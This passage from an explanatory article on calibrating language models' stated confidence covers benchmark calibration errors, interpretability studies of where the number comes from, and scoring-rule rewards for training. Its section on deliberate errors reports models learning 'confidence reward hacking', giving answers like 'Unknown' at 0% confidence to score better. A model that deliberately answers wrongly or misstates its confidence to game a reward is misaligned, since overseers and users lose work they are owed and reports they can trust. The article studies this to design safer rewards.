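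Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this figure is at least as high as ECE on the same bins. When the benchmark first appeared, models scored below 10% with calibration errors above 80. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) soon found significantly lower errors in those two reasoning models. The August 2025 entry below comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the February 2026 entries from a copy of the Wikipedia article of the same name, and the newest from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard.

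| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | most accurate | 25.3% | 50 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |
| Late 2026 | most accurate | 54.8% | 39 |
| Late 2026 | second | 46.5% | 20 |
| Late 2026 | third | 46.4% | 51 |

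The second and third models in the newest ranking are almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Like ECE, this measure can't be smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence, so the second model's average confidence is at most 66.5%. The third model would have the same error if it stated about 97% confidence in every answer. An overseer therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its position in the ranking.

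The error can also stay the same while behavior changes. The best model of August 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had an error of 50, but Gemini's accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher, so its average confidence was probably about 20 points higher too.

Scale Labs' leaderboard lists no calibration error for some recent entries, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which got 46.1% right. It doesn't report AUROC either, so an overseer can't tell whether a model with a calibration error of 51 states slightly higher confidence when it is right, in which case relabeling the confidence numbers could repair them, or states the same confidence for every answer.

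### Questions chosen to defeat models

These figures probably overstate how badly calibrated the same models are on ordinary questions. Humanity's Last Exam accepted an open-ended question for human review only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if those models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. SimpleQA used a similar filter, keeping a question only if at least one of GPT-4's responses was wrong.

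Selecting benchmark questions because a model got them wrong can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If the benchmark keeps only the 100 it got wrong, the model will show 90% confidence and zero accuracy.

A newer model that played no part in the filtering is affected too, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the newer model also states 90% confidence on all 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It gets 855 of the 900 questions that the older model got right, and 45 of the 100 that the older model got wrong. The benchmark keeps only those last 100 questions, so the newer model's calibration error rises from zero on the full set to 45 percentage points on the benchmark, where it states 90% confidence but is right 45% of the time.

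Selection can't explain the difference between models given the same exam. The model with an error of 20 shows that a model can express much lower confidence on these questions without being less accurate.

Wrong answer keys add to the measured calibration error, since a model that is confident and right is scored as confident and wrong. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this finding. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually revised fork of the exam. It includes a year of corrections but also replaces some easy questions with harder ones. Corrected keys should lower calibration error and harder questions should raise it, so results on the two versions aren't directly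 comparable.

Overseers can create the same selection effect themselves. Suppose a company sends each request to a cheap model first and passes it to a stronger model only if a check finds the cheap model's answer wrong. The stronger model then receives questions selected for being hard for models. Even if its stated confidence is well calibrated across all the company's requests, it will probably be too high on these, so the overseer has to measure the model's success rate on them separately.

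## Where the stated number comes from inside the model

An overseer doesn't need to know how a model produces its stated confidence to measure how often the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. But whether the result holds for new questions depends partly on how the model produces the number. The model might base it on an internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. The number might also reflect how firmly the model has settled on the answer, or be one that often follows similar answers in its training text. Researchers can test these possibilities in open models by changing the activations and checking whether the stated number changes.

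### From the answer to the number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses. A model might compute its confidence only when asked for it, using the earlier question and answer. Or it might assess the answer while processing it, store the result and retrieve it when asked.

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt showed a question and the model's earlier answer, then asked the model to pick one of ten confidence categories without reasoning first. The places that matter most in this prompt are the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end, after which the model writes its rating. A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the model computes its activations at the line break before it reads the request for a rating.

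The first experiment used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's activations. The pattern was the difference between the average activations for 25 answers rated "almost certain" and 25 rated "no chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern can't simply encode the difference between right and wrong. Adding the pattern at the line break raised stated confidence and subtracting it lowered confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

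Next, they tested whether the line break holds enough information to set the rating. They overwrote the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which made stated confidence fall to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at a single position and layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

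To test whether the line break held only a copy of the answer, the researchers swapped its activations between questions. When they replaced the activation for a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the model gave a lower rating, even though the original question and answer stayed in the prompt. The opposite swap raised the rating. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, which controlled for the disturbance caused by inserting any activation from another question.

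Finally, they blocked attention between chosen tokens, so that one could no longer use information from the other. This experiment used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break drawing on the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon drawing on the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
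| Final colon drawing on the question and answer | about 10% | – |
| Final colon drawing on the token after the line break (control) | about 10% | – |

Information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. Blocking the colon's direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, which is evidence against the first hypothesis.

The line break isn't the only route, though. With the full prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, probably because the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them had already passed the information along. When the researchers blocked every later token's access to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the line break keep its access, 40% changed.

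The experiments also tested the model while it was reading its answer back. A transformer computes the same activations when reading a text as when writing it, provided that everything before the text is the same. Here the preceding text was different, because the prompt began by introducing the answer as one the model had given before. The evidence therefore shows that Gemma assesses an answer before it reads the request for a rating. It is reasonable to infer that Gemma also does this while first writing the answer.

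The stored assessment contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the token from which the model starts its answer had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to second-order accounts of human confidence, in which people evaluate a decision partly with information that did not drive it. In principle, such an evaluation lets a person or a model notice an error after committing to it. In Gemma, however, stated confidence was no more accurate than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

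### What carries over to a reasoning model

The study includes one reasoning model, Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. It wrote traces of up to 1,024 tokens on the same kind of trivia questions. For this model, the patching experiment overwrote the question and the whole response, including the trace. Restoring the line break after the answer again recovered a substantial part of the lost confidence, and swaps again shifted ratings toward those of the donor question. The shifts were mostly upward, probably because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "almost certain", which left few questions with low ratings.

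Replacing the activation at the line break with an uninformative average disrupted Gemma's ratings but not Magistral's. Activations along the trace predicted stated confidence increasingly well toward its end, and the last token predicted it about as well as the line break did. The line break therefore holds enough information to influence Magistral's rating, but the model can also get that information from the trace.

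This fits Podolak and Verma's finding that a second model could identify wrong answers from the trace text almost as well as the first model's stated confidence did. But how Magistral gets from the trace to the number is unknown, because Kumaran and colleagues report no steering or attention-blocking results for it. They also told Magistral to give its rating without further reasoning, whereas a model that first discusses its confidence at length could change or override its stored assessment.

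### Circuits that raise the number

A stored assessment can be systematically wrong. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that push stated confidence too high. They studied Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two 3-billion-parameter models that don't reason before answering. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured internal confidence just before the model wrote the rating, by taking its average score for high numbers, such as 90, and subtracting its average score for low ones, such as 10.

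They then replaced wrong answers in the conversation with the correct ones and selected the cases in which this measure fell sharply, meaning that the model rated its own wrong answer well above the right one. They compared the activations in the two versions to estimate how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference. The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least about 70% of the effect on their own. Removing them cut the measure by 74% to 79%. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three datasets.

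The researchers also tested what these components respond to. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect" instead of the correct answer, "politician". They replaced wrong answers like this one with four kinds of substitute and measured the average change.

| Substitute for the model's answer | Example | Change in the confidence measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
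| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by similar amounts, so these components do not distinguish true answers from false ones. They seem to raise confidence in the answer the model itself gave. The models may still be sensitive to the truth in other cases, because Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. When the correct answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different.

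The researchers also steered the ten main components toward lower confidence, which reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.020. Slightly weaker steering left ECE at 0.063 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 against 0.161). The stronger steering therefore probably pushed the ratings closer together, which corrected their average but made them worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who only wants to correct the average doesn't need access to the network. Platt scaling, which uses graded answers to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual success rates, reached an ECE of 0.008 on the same task.

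### Correctness or commitment

If confidence attaches to the answer a model has given, it should predict what the model later does with that answer. Kumaran tested this in a later, single-author study. The design resembles experiments in which a rodent chooses a side by smell and then decides whether to keep waiting for an uncertain reward. For reasoning models it has three steps:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
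2. In a separate call, it sees the question, trace and answer, and chooses one of ten confidence categories.
3. In another call, it sees the same material without the rating, and chooses either to give the answer to a user or to say "I don't know".

The choice first appears in the third step. For each set of questions, Kumaran computed two AUROCs, one for how well the rating predicted the later choice and one for how well it predicted correctness. The decision–truth gap is the difference between them.

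The study covered four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B) on four datasets. The ratings predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the median gap in AUROC was 0.16. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B's ratings had an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for the later choice. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the ratings hardly varied and the AUROC was 0.62 for correctness and 0.54 for the later choice.

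Four models without reasoning showed a similar gap for stated confidence, with a median of 0.13, but the median gap for their answer-token probabilities was only 0.02. These probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the confidence categories.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning switched off. Right after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain, one probe predicted that choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the choice appeared once the model had answered.

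The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 arises partly because the model computes its choice from these same activations, while correctness depends on facts it may not know. The more informative result is that the two probes used almost perpendicular directions in activation space, so an answer's position along one direction reveals little about its position along the other. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) also found separate internal directions for accuracy and stated confidence.

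Steering experiments linked Gemma 4's confidence ratings to its choice to answer or abstain. Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low ratings and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model toward low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

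### Could an honest number produce the same gap?

A gap between the two AUROCs doesn't by itself show that a rating measures something other than correctness. Suppose a model gives perfectly calibrated ratings of 90% to 50 answers and 60% to another 50, so that 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. If the model commits to every answer rated 90% and abstains on the rest, its ratings predict that choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Their AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some answers rated 90% are wrong and many rated 60% are right. Calibrated ratings can therefore produce a gap of 0.30, almost twice the median that Kumaran found.

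Kumaran recognizes this problem and tries to exclude it by removing from each rating the part that evidence about correctness can explain. In models without reasoning, the calibrated probability of the chosen option stands in for that evidence. With c for the rating and e for this probability, a linear regression leaves the remainder

r = c − (α + βe)

Across the eight model-dataset combinations without reasoning, r still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment and independent of correctness.

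That conclusion goes further than the analysis allows. Kumaran argues that if a rating were only a noisy reading of the evidence, r would be pure noise and would predict neither outcome. But in the rival explanation, the model commits when its confidence, including the noise, passes a threshold, so the noise also affects the choice. If two answers have equally strong evidence, worth 0.7, but the model internally assesses one at 0.8 and the other at 0.6, the remainders are +0.1 and −0.1. If the model commits to anything above 0.7, these remainders predict both choices perfectly but are unrelated to correctness, even though the model has no separate readiness to commit.

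The analysis rules out noise that arises only when the model writes its rating, because the model makes its later choice without seeing that rating. Whatever r measures must influence both the rating and the choice. It could be a separate tendency to stand by an answer, or a persistent error in the model's estimate that the answer is right. Announcing a larger penalty for errors before asking for the rating could help distinguish these explanations, because the penalty should make the model less willing to commit but gives it no reason to change its estimate.

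In some combinations, r predicted correctness worse than chance, which Kumaran treats as further evidence against the rival explanation. But the regression can produce this result by itself. When a rating hardly varies, subtracting a multiple of the token probability leaves a remainder, r, that ranks answers in the reverse order of that probability. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of Gemma 4's numerical ratings were exactly 100. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness, so reversing its ranking would give 0.20, and the remainder's AUROC was 0.215. The category ratings vary more, so the distortion should be smaller for them, but they also cluster near the top of the scale.

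The analysis is weaker still for reasoning models, because the answer's probability near the end of the trace is a poor measure of evidence. Kumaran could measure this probability in seven of the 16 combinations, and in four of those it was worse than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After Kumaran subtracted the effects of this probability and of whether the answer was right, the ratings kept a median of 87% of their power to predict the choice.

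That figure doesn't settle the matter, since subtracting a weak stand-in leaves most of the real evidence in the rating. Subtracting correctness doesn't solve the problem either, because in the example with honest ratings of 90% and 60%, the remainder would still predict every choice. Kumaran doesn't report how well the remainder predicts correctness in reasoning models. In these models, stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness, but the results don't show why.

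### Whether the wording of a trace matches internal uncertainty

A trace also conveys confidence through its wording, for example when a step begins with "clearly" or "perhaps". Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared this wording with internal estimates of confidence at each step of the trace. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. For a step s with decisiveness D(s) and internal confidence C(s), the match is

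F(s) = 1 − |D(s) − C(s)|

The researchers estimated C(s) in three ways. The first combines token probabilities with hidden states, the activations at each token, and carries forward uncertainty from earlier steps. The second is DeepConf's token confidence, divided by 8 and capped at 1. The third resamples the trace ten times from just before a step and counts how many continuations agree with the original step. The table shows averages for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B, on competition mathematics (AIME) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

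| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Wording | Hidden states | Token confidence | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME | 62.8% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek 8B, HLE | 6.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Both models sounded less decisive on the harder questions, but the change was small compared with the fall in accuracy. A failed solution can contain many correct steps that deserve firm wording, so the firm tone isn't necessarily dishonest. But an overseer can't judge the chance of a right answer from the average tone of a trace.

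How well the model's tone matches its internal confidence depends heavily on how that confidence is estimated. On HLE, the confidence expressed in QwQ-32B's wording was 0.06 below its token confidence but 0.27 below the hidden-state estimate. Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of scale. Dividing token confidence by 10 instead of 8 would lower every uncapped value by a fifth and change the apparent match, even though the model is the same.

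The formula also gives high scores when the wording and internal confidence are at similar levels, even if the wording doesn't follow changes in confidence. If internal confidence varied evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 and the wording always scored 0.75, the average match would be 0.925. This constant wording would still do well on Gani and colleagues' dataset-level score, which gives equal weight to each part of the confidence range that a model uses. They found averages between 0.66 and 0.78 for the two models, depending on the estimate.

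They also found that reasoning training did not by itself improve the match, and that prompts designed to improve it in other models mostly failed in reasoning models. Because the three estimates disagree, it is hard to say how large the mismatch is.

### What an overseer can take the number to report

Overseers can most safely read a stated number as the model's assessment of an answer it has already given. In Gemma and Magistral, changing internal activations changed the number systematically, so it isn't just a conventional phrase added at the end. But the model can favor an answer because it gave that answer, and no experiment has shown that the number estimates the probability that the answer is right. To use the number as a probability, an overseer still needs the measured success rate of similar answers given the same number.

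The number is more informative about what the model will do next, so an overseer could use it to predict whether the model will submit an answer or withhold it. But the rating and the decision to submit seem to depend on the same assessment, so the decision is not an independent check on a high rating.

The decision to withhold an answer can also be a weak filter for errors. In Kumaran's test on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash was right on 31.8% of questions. When it could withhold answers, it withheld 22.8% of the wrong ones and 7.1% of the right ones. About 36% of the answers it still gave were right.

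## How scoring rules can make stated confidence honest, and where they fail

A developer who wants a model's stated confidence to match its chance of being right can base part of the training reward on a scoring rule. This is a formula that computes a score from the stated confidence and whether the answer was right. Some natural formulas reward exaggeration, and others reward deliberate errors.

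### Why an honest number earns the best score

Suppose an answer is right with probability p, given everything the model has to go on, and the model states a confidence of c. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), partly because other ways of grading forecasts tempted forecasters to hedge. As a penalty for a single answer, it averages

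p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the model does best by stating c = p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report and 0.33 for a report of 0.9.

The logarithmic rule pays ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The average score is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope in c is

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)

The slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above it, so the honest report again has the highest average score. With p at 0.6, an honest report scores −0.67 on average and a report of 90% scores −0.98. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 100%. A wrong answer stated at 99.9% scores −6.9.

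Leonard Savage described the whole family of such rules in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007). The argument, which *Informational Substitutes* (2017) also sets out, is geometric. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in p, so choosing a report means choosing a line. Take any strictly convex curve G(p) and let a report of c select the tangent to the curve at c. The scores are then the heights of that tangent at p = 1 and p = 0:

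score if right = G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c)

score if wrong = G(c) − cG′(c)

A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The model therefore gets its highest expected score, G(p), by choosing the tangent at p, which means reporting p. G(p) is −p(1 − p) for the Brier rule and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) for the logarithmic rule.

All these rules give the same report the best expected score, but they penalize wrong reports differently. Under the Brier rule, stating 57% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.005 to the expected penalty, and so does stating 97% when it is 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the same two errors add 0.010 and 0.053. The second error matters more to an overseer with the earlier payoffs, who would accept the answer at 97% and gain 1.6 units on average instead of the 2.6 from checking it. The Brier rule only weakly discourages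 that error.

### A linear rule pays for extreme reports

It may seem simpler to penalize the plain distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. The average penalty is then

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c = p − (2p − 1)c

When p is above one half, the expected penalty falls as c rises, so the best report is always 100%. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.48 if it honestly reports 60% and 0.40 if it reports 100%. When p is below one half, the best report is 0%.

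Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, get this point wrong in a side remark. Their method doesn't train the model at all. The model plays 50 rounds of a multiple-choice quiz, receives a score for its stated confidence in each round, and then reads the record of those rounds before each new question. The scores follow a logarithmic rule, which is strictly proper, meaning that the honest report is the only best one. But they also discuss a symmetric linear alternative and call it strictly proper too. Under that rule, right and wrong answers at the same confidence gain and lose equal amounts. If the amount is c − 1/k for a question with k options, the expected score is

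p(c − 1/k) − (1 − p)(c − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(c − 1/k)

With four options and p at 0.6, an honest report earns 0.07 and a report of 99% earns 0.148, so the rule isn't proper. The word "symmetric" may have caused the mistake. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) calls a rule symmetric if its scores stay the same when the outcomes swap labels. The Brier and logarithmic rules are symmetric in that sense, and both are proper.

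The slip doesn't affect the main results, which use the logarithmic rule. Across four models, average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130, but prompting the models to think step by step, without any quiz, lowered it to 0.166. The two reasoning models tested gained little. ECE fell from 0.101 to 0.087 in o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.139 in GPT-OSS-20B, and AUROC dropped in both. Showing a model its past scores evidently helps much less than training it on them.

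### Rewarding the answer and the number together

Reasoning training usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model also states a confidence, its expected reward is its probability of being right, whatever number it states, so it loses no reward by falsely claiming 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The trained model answered 63.0% of questions correctly. Its Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 100% every time.

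Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward can fail because the model chooses both the answer and the confidence it states. It can usually find an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as "unknown" or a negative total for a counting problem, and truthfully state 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. The table compares this strategy with an honest attempt at a question where the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

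| Reward | Best answer, stated at 60% | Deliberate error, stated at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |

Under the Brier penalty alone, the deliberate error beats every answer that is less than certain. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the penalty from the reward for correctness. With y again as the outcome, 1 or 0, the reward is y − (c − y)², and its expected value is

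p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

An honest report earns p² on average, where p is the model's true chance of being right. This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating p as its confidence. The logarithmic score doesn't combine as well with a reward for correctness. With that score, an honest report earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below about 0.648. On those questions, the model earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

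Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards favor the answer more likely to be right. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p f(p) + (1 − p)g(p) on average. If the rule is proper, the honest report maximizes the average reward, so small changes in the report have almost no effect and the slope of this expression in p is f(p) − g(p). The likelier answer therefore earns more on average as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Because f(c) − g(c) never shrinks as c rises, a developer needs to check this condition only at c = 0.

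When the reward is correctness minus k times the Brier penalty, the gap at zero is 1 − k, so any weight k up to 1 is safe. For the logarithmic score, the gap is minus infinity, but a developer can still use that score by limiting the stated confidence and giving the score a small weight. For example, if confidence stays between 1/203 and 202/203, weights up to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, are safe.

Tan and colleagues also link these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Answering pays only when p is above t. Imagine that the model takes this quiz at every threshold t at once, and that its stated confidence settles each case, so that it answers where t is below c and abstains elsewhere. If the quiz at threshold t has the weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns

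∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²

and a wrong one earns −c². These are exactly the rewards for correctness minus the Brier penalty. In effect, the combined reward trains a model for overseers with every possible threshold, but gives little weight to those with thresholds near 1.

The reward worked well in Damani and colleagues' experiment. The last two columns average over six datasets that played no part in the training.

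| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE elsewhere | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Damani and colleagues had also prompted the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence. When they left out that analysis, ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward. In a second experiment, on mathematics, ECE was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with correctness alone, at nearly the same accuracy.

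Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward, written as 2c − c² for correct answers and −c² for wrong ones. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors with confidence above 0.7, which they class as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

They also trained a model to write a marker in its trace whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Writing the marker therefore gives a higher expected score when the chance of a right answer is below about 0.57. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so an overseer who relied on it would still miss about four errors in ten.

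### Deliberate errors in trained models

Tan and colleagues call the deliberate error "confidence reward hacking" and tested whether it happens. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with different rewards and split the test questions by difficulty. Their version of HotpotQA removes two sources at random from each question, while BigMath and DeepMath contain math problems. The table shows accuracy after training.

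| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × logarithmic score | 62.7% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 53.3% |
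| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the Brier penalty is doubled, a model scores better by answering wrongly on purpose if its probability p of answering correctly is below 0.5. On HotpotQA the model behaved much as expected, losing about 15% of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. It often gave an answer such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

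The theory is better at predicting what a model has an incentive to do than what it will learn to do. On hard BigMath problems, where most answers were wrong anyway, training with twice the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy, so the model apparently never learned to give up. On DeepMath, it gave up on every problem, including easy ones that it could have solved more than half the time. This may be because a model that has stopped trying produces no right answers, so it can't learn that trying would earn more reward.

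A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Training with it led to only 33.1% accuracy on easy DeepMath problems, about 20 points lower than training with a reward for correctness alone.

Among the safe rewards, the choice also affects whether the remaining errors tend toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how heavily they penalize overconfidence compared with underconfidence. Models trained with rewards more lenient toward overconfidence tended to be more overconfident. An overseer who loses far more from accepting a wrong answer than from checking a right one would prefer a reward that penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

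### Training only the number

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to fix the answer before scoring the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answer trivia questions, then applied reinforcement learning only to the tokens that state its confidence. They could safely use a logarithmic score because the model could no longer gain reward by choosing a wrong answer. They clipped the confidence slightly to keep the penalty finite. On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%.

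The improvement carried over unevenly to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, ECE rose slightly after training, from 0.282 to 0.293, while AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. The model's stated confidence on CommonsenseQA became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still didn't match how often the model was right.

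Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning. At the point where the model is about to write its confidence, they read off the probability qᵢ of each whole number i from 0 to 100 and minimize

Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might state. Its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p. Across five datasets, average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.439 to 0.188 in Ministral 8B, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 in Qwen2.5 7B. Even on HotpotQA, the source of the training questions, the Qwen model's ECE was 0.421. The proof describes the best possible result of training, and the Qwen model ended up far from it.

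None of these models reasons at length before it answers. A reasoning model can state its confidence before or after its reasoning trace. The number should be the chance that an attempt will succeed if stated before the trace, and the chance that this particular answer is right if stated after it.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its confidence both before and after reasoning, and score each number against its own target. If 204 is the right total in the counting problem and six attempts in ten reach it, the target before reasoning is 0.6 for every attempt. The target after reasoning is 1 for the attempts that reached 204 and 0 for the others. The reward adds a Brier term for each number to the reward for correctness. Because every attempt at a question shares the same target before reasoning, the training signal for the first number was weak and the estimates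 collapsed to a few values. To prevent this, Finlay and colleagues trained only the first number for 400 of the 500 steps in their 7-billion-parameter model.

On mathematics problems like those in training, the second number had an ECE of 0.028 in this model, compared with 0.092 when they used Damani and colleagues' reward. In a 30-billion-parameter model the two were close, at 0.022 and 0.029, but on GPQA the gap was wide, at 0.025 and 0.130. (They chose each method's best checkpoint on the same mathematics problems that they report, so those figures are probably somewhat flattering for every method.)

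Swapping the two targets raised the larger model's ECE on GPQA from 0.025 to 0.143. In the smaller model, the swap slightly lowered ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised it on the other three datasets. The evidence for matching the targets therefore comes mainly from questions unlike those in training.

### Habitual numbers

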